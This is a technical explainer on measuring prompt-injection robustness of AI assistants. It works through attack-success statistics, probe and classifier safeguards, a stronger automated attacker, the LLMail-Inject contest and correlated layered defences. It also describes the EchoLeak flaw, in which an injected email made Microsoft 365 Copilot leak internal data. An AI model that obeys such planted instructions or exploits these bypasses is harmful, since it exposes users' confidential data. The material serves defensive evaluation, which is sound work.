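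Gray Swan estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. The table compares these estimates with the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an older test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The next three rows come from the Opus 5 card, and the last from Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses a larger attack set.

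| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, larger set | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The measured figure is lower than the predicted one in every case. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because a published rate of 0.5% could be anything from 0.45% to 0.55%, and the resulting prediction for Opus 4.8, between 6.5% and 7.9%, is still above the measured figure. So the attempts can't all be independent and have the same probability of success.

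They could still be independent within each task, because tasks differ in difficulty. If task *s* has its own success probability *p*ₛ, the average over tasks satisfies

mean { 1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)^*k* } ≤ 1 − (1 − mean *p*ₛ)^*k*

The simple formula for the success rate after k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average success rate for one attempt, is exact for more than one attempt only if every task has the same probability of success. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt on one task in twenty and no chance on the other nineteen. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.5%, as it was for Opus 4.8. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 79% chance on the weak task, so the average across all twenty is 4.0%, compared with the 7.2% that the formula gives.

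Other tests in the Opus 5 card show this kind of clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all on the same task. If the successes had been spread evenly and independently, they would have broken about nine of the tasks.

The gap between prediction and measurement should therefore not reassure a developer much, because an application that resembles the weak task has a risk far above the average. The average also mixes different kinds of work. On the larger set, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer, 0.3% in programming and 0.0% with ordinary tools. The mail assistant is closest to the ordinary tools group.

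An attacker can also spread attempts over many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker can expect two successes. But the outcomes may be far from independent because identical assistants are reading the same text, so an email that works on one may work on hundreds.

To keep the chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts below 1%, a defence has to hold the success rate per attempt below 0.067%, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. For 200 attempts, the rate has to be below 0.005%. Few measured defences come near these rates, so it makes sense to reduce the number of attempts as well. The application can limit how many messages from unknown senders the assistant reads in a day. It should also avoid telling outsiders which check stopped them. An attacker with many addresses can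 get around a limit per sender, but will be slower and easier to notice.

### Claude Opus 5 with and without safeguards

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on programming, computer use and browsing, each with and without additional safeguards. For programming and computer use, the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic used what it calls auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The attacker had 200 attempts per task in programming and computer use, and ten in browsing. The percentages are the shares of attempts that succeeded, and the numbers in brackets are how many tasks were broken at least once.

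| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

On programming tasks, changing the model cut the attack success rate by a factor of about twelve, and adding the probes to Opus 5 cut it by another factor of three. Even so, the attacker broke one task in ten at least once. The share of attempts that succeed is the more useful measure for an operator who expects to block an attacker early, while the share of tasks broken at least once is more relevant if nobody is monitoring for attacks.

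The zero for browsing got the most attention. It gave The Decoder the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The zero is mostly due to auto mode. With auto mode on, the older Opus 4.8 had already allowed only one success in 1,290 attempts, and the difference between one success and none could be chance. The model itself also improved, since the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70%.

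Even zero successes on 129 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The attacks may also have been easier for auto mode to resist than they look. In the version of this test in the Fable 5.1 card, red-teamers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and evaluators then reused them on newer models. An attacker who studied auto mode itself might do better. The robustness results also don't include false positive rates for the probes or the classifier, so they don't measure how much harmless work the safeguards interrupt.

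Anthropic runs these safeguards in its own products, such as its browser extension. A developer building a mail assistant on the API shouldn't count on having them and should base plans on the figures for the model alone, plus whatever checks the application adds.

The Opus 5 card also gave results without extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons before acting, but Gray Swan later found that thinking had been on in those runs. After the correction, the attack success rate for Opus 5 operating a computer was 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without it. A developer who turns thinking off to save money may therefore have a much weaker defence than the published figures suggest.

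### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

The attacker in the programming tests is a program called Shade. Gray Swan trains it on the 40 test tasks against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the newest models without adapting it to them.

For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan built a stronger version, with longer training on a more varied set of attacks. The tasks stayed the same, and so did the allowance of 200 attempts per task. These are the shares of successful attempts, with thinking on:

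| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

One model resisted 97% of attempts from one attacker but only 9% from a stronger one. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of five, but given 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded on all 40 tasks. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have such favourable conditions. It still plans to make the stronger attacker its main test for programming.

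Fable 5.1 also did much better against fixed attacks. With the contest attacks, the attack success rate for programming was 0.3% after 15 attempts. The tasks in the two tests differ, but a developer who had seen only this result would have had no reason to expect the other.

Part of this weakness comes from another safety measure. When a separate classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

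That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have diverted the most effective attacks. Some attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 without involving the older model.

The same mechanism helps explain why Opus 5's rate against the older attacker rose from 0.56% in its own card to 2.68% in the later one. In the later test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests sent to Opus 5. An application that depends on a particular model's resistance should therefore log which model answered, if the provider discloses it.

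### Comparing results across attack sets

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, and both figures come from the same 1,810 attacks. But Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, and OpenAI gives no figure for Astra without them, so developers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

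It would be a mistake to set Astra's 8.5% beside the 2.0% for Opus 5 in its own card. That card used 1,130 attacks on 28 tasks, and the later Fable 5.1 card used 1,804 attacks on 37. Gray Swan's newer attacks are harder for the same models:

| Model | Smaller set (1,130 attacks) | Larger sets (1,804 or 1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

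Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two cards because the test changed, including the attacks, the tasks and the passing of some requests to an older model, not because the model became less secure. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Fable 5.1's 1.0% is more reasonable, since the two larger sets come from the same series of contests and are nearly the same size. The comparison still isn't exact because Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards aimed at prompt injection, while Astra had its safeguards on.

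Even within one set, some comparisons are unfair. Models that were targets in the contest tend to do worse on the resulting attacks, because people wrote those attacks against them. Anthropic therefore left these models out of the later card.

In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the previous model. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, compared with about three on Gray Swan's attacks. The internal tests use GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra may have been better prepared for them. One test counts single attempts and the other counts success within 15 attempts, which also affects the ratio, but far too little to explain the difference.

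Anthropic's September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5, *System Card* (2026), reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models are also improving. Pogorelec (2026) reports progress with Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

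### LLMail-Inject

Adaptive attacks can come from people as well as automated attackers. Microsoft and academic partners ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, against a simulated mail assistant much like the one described here. Participants wrote emails that tried to make the assistant send a particular message to an address of the attacker's choosing. The 839 participants produced 208,095 different submissions (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025).

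The contest used four kinds of defence, first separately and then together: marking the untrusted text, a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which reads a model's activations. In some levels the attacker's email was certain to reach the model, and in others it first had to rank highly in the assistant's email search.

After each attempt, participants could see whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had flagged it, and whether the resulting tool call had the right recipient and content. Real attackers rarely get such detailed feedback, so the contest was a hard test of the defences. The published submissions are a fixed set, however, so testing a detector on them shows only whether it can catch texts people wrote to beat other defences.

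### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Developers often put several defences in a row, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the application withholds an email if either flags it. It is tempting to multiply the miss rates and conclude that only 1% of attacks get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

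The second detector misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first only if the two detectors fail independently. They usually don't, because a text that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other.

Take 1,000 attacks. In 900 of them the wording is familiar, and each detector independently misses 2%. The other 100 are in a language that was rare in both detectors' training data, and each detector misses 82% of those. Each detector then misses 18 + 82 = 100 attacks, or 10%. Together they miss

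900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 68

or 6.8% of the attacks, almost seven times what simple multiplication predicts. An attacker who notices the pattern will use only that language and get past both detectors 67% of the time.

For two detectors with a 10% miss rate, the joint rate depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second detector misses exactly the attacks that the first one misses, 10% get through and the second detector catches no additional attacks. It still raises false alarms, and two detectors that each have a 1% false positive rate will together flag up to 2% of harmless messages.

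A study can test whether two defences are independent by measuring results with no defence, with each defence alone, and with both together. Meta did this on AgentDojo with Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, two parts of its LlamaFirewall toolkit. AlignmentCheck is a language model that checks whether an agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6% |
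| Prompt Guard 2 only | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck only | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Prompt Guard 2 alone let through 43% of the attacks that had worked without a defence, and AlignmentCheck alone let through 16%. If those failures were independent, about 1.2% of attacks would still succeed with both in place. The measured rate, which VentureBeat also cites in its comparison of vendors, is 1.75%. In the table, removing Prompt Guard 2 raises that rate to 2.9%, and removing AlignmentCheck instead raises it to 7.5%. AlignmentCheck stops more attacks, but it needs a large language model. With both layers on, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%.

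Paul and Nandy tested four defences together on a system of six agents. If each defence had removed the same share of attacks in combination as it did alone, 6.6% of attacks through tool results and descriptions would have succeeded, and 1.3% of attacks on the orchestrator. They measured 4.6% and 3.4%. Defences can therefore do better or worse together than multiplying their individual results would suggest, so a developer has to measure the combination.

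Anthropic argues that the two parts of auto mode fail independently because the probes check incoming text while the classifier checks outgoing tool calls. Checking different things does help, because an attacker who wants a file can reword an email in many ways, but the resulting tool call still has to send the file somewhere. It doesn't guarantee that the failures are statistically independent, and the browsing results can't be used to test this because they don't include either part alone.

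The programming results suggest that attacks that work on the model are somewhat more likely to get past the probes too, so a safeguard may add less to a model that already resists most attacks. Against the stronger attacker, the attack success rate with probes was about 20% of the rate without them for Opus 5, 39% for Fable 5 and 81% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks unaided, and the ones that worked on it were apparently also hard for the probes to detect.

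Layered defences are weaker if an attacker can test the layers one at a time. Suppose there are two layers, and each independently lets through one attack in a hundred. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 10,000 tries on average. If the attacker learns which layer stopped the attack, and can fix the part that failed without spoiling the rest, about 200 tries may be enough.

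### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's mail and company files. An attacker could exploit it by sending the user an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it leak internal data to the attacker's server. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said it knew of no affected customers.

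Four boundaries failed in turn:

| Boundary | What should have happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Outside mail stays apart from confidential files | Both entered the same model input |
| Detection | A classifier flags the injected instructions | It took the email for ordinary text |
| Output | A filter removes links to outside servers | It didn't recognize every form of link |
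| Network | The user's browser loads images only from permitted sites | A permitted Microsoft service could pass the request on |

Only the second is a failure to recognize an attack. The link filter and the list of permitted sites were ordinary rules, which protect only against the cases their authors thought of. Both had gaps, as did the list of dangerous names in Semantic Kernel's search tool.

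Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but it didn't explain in its advisory which of the four boundaries it changed. This matters to anyone building a similar system, because a better classifier or a more complete link filter would stop this attack, but the next one might still succeed. Separating outside mail from confidential files would remove the conditions that all attacks of this kind depend on.

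Information-flow labels would do this without banning outside mail. If an answer drew on a stranger's email and an internal file, its label would allow only the user to read it, so the application would refuse to load any image in the answer from an outside address, however the link was written. Developers who don't want to track labels can get part of the benefit by never loading images automatically in the assistant's answers.

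EchoLeak also shows how little of an attack an operator may see. An assistant read mail and a browser fetched an image, with no suspicious login or malicious program. To reconstruct such a leak, an operator would need a log of which documents went into each answer and which addresses the answer caused the browser to contact.

### OWASP's ranking and the number of known incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, puts prompt injection first in its 2026 ranking of risks to applications built on language models, but its count of incidents involving prompt injection is low. The two are compatible because a risk ranking reflects what an attack could do, while an incident count includes only what somebody noticed, understood and reported.

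Several things keep the count of real attacks low. A company that finds its files on the internet may record a data leak without learning that an email caused it. Flaws like EchoLeak may never enter the count, because researchers report them and the vendor repairs them before any known misuse. Khodayari and colleagues' web survey showed that attempts are not rare, but few of them may ever have reached an agent that could do harm.

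Under-reporting is only one possible explanation for the low incident count. Attackers may still have easier ways in, such as stolen passwords, or most assistants may not yet be able to do much damage. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence for any of these explanations. The tools and data a model can reach are a better guide to an application's risk than either the ranking or the count. Prompt injection can do little harm through a chatbot that answers questions from public documentation, despite ranking first, but an assistant that can read every file and write to any address could cause serious harm even if almost nobody has reported such an attack.
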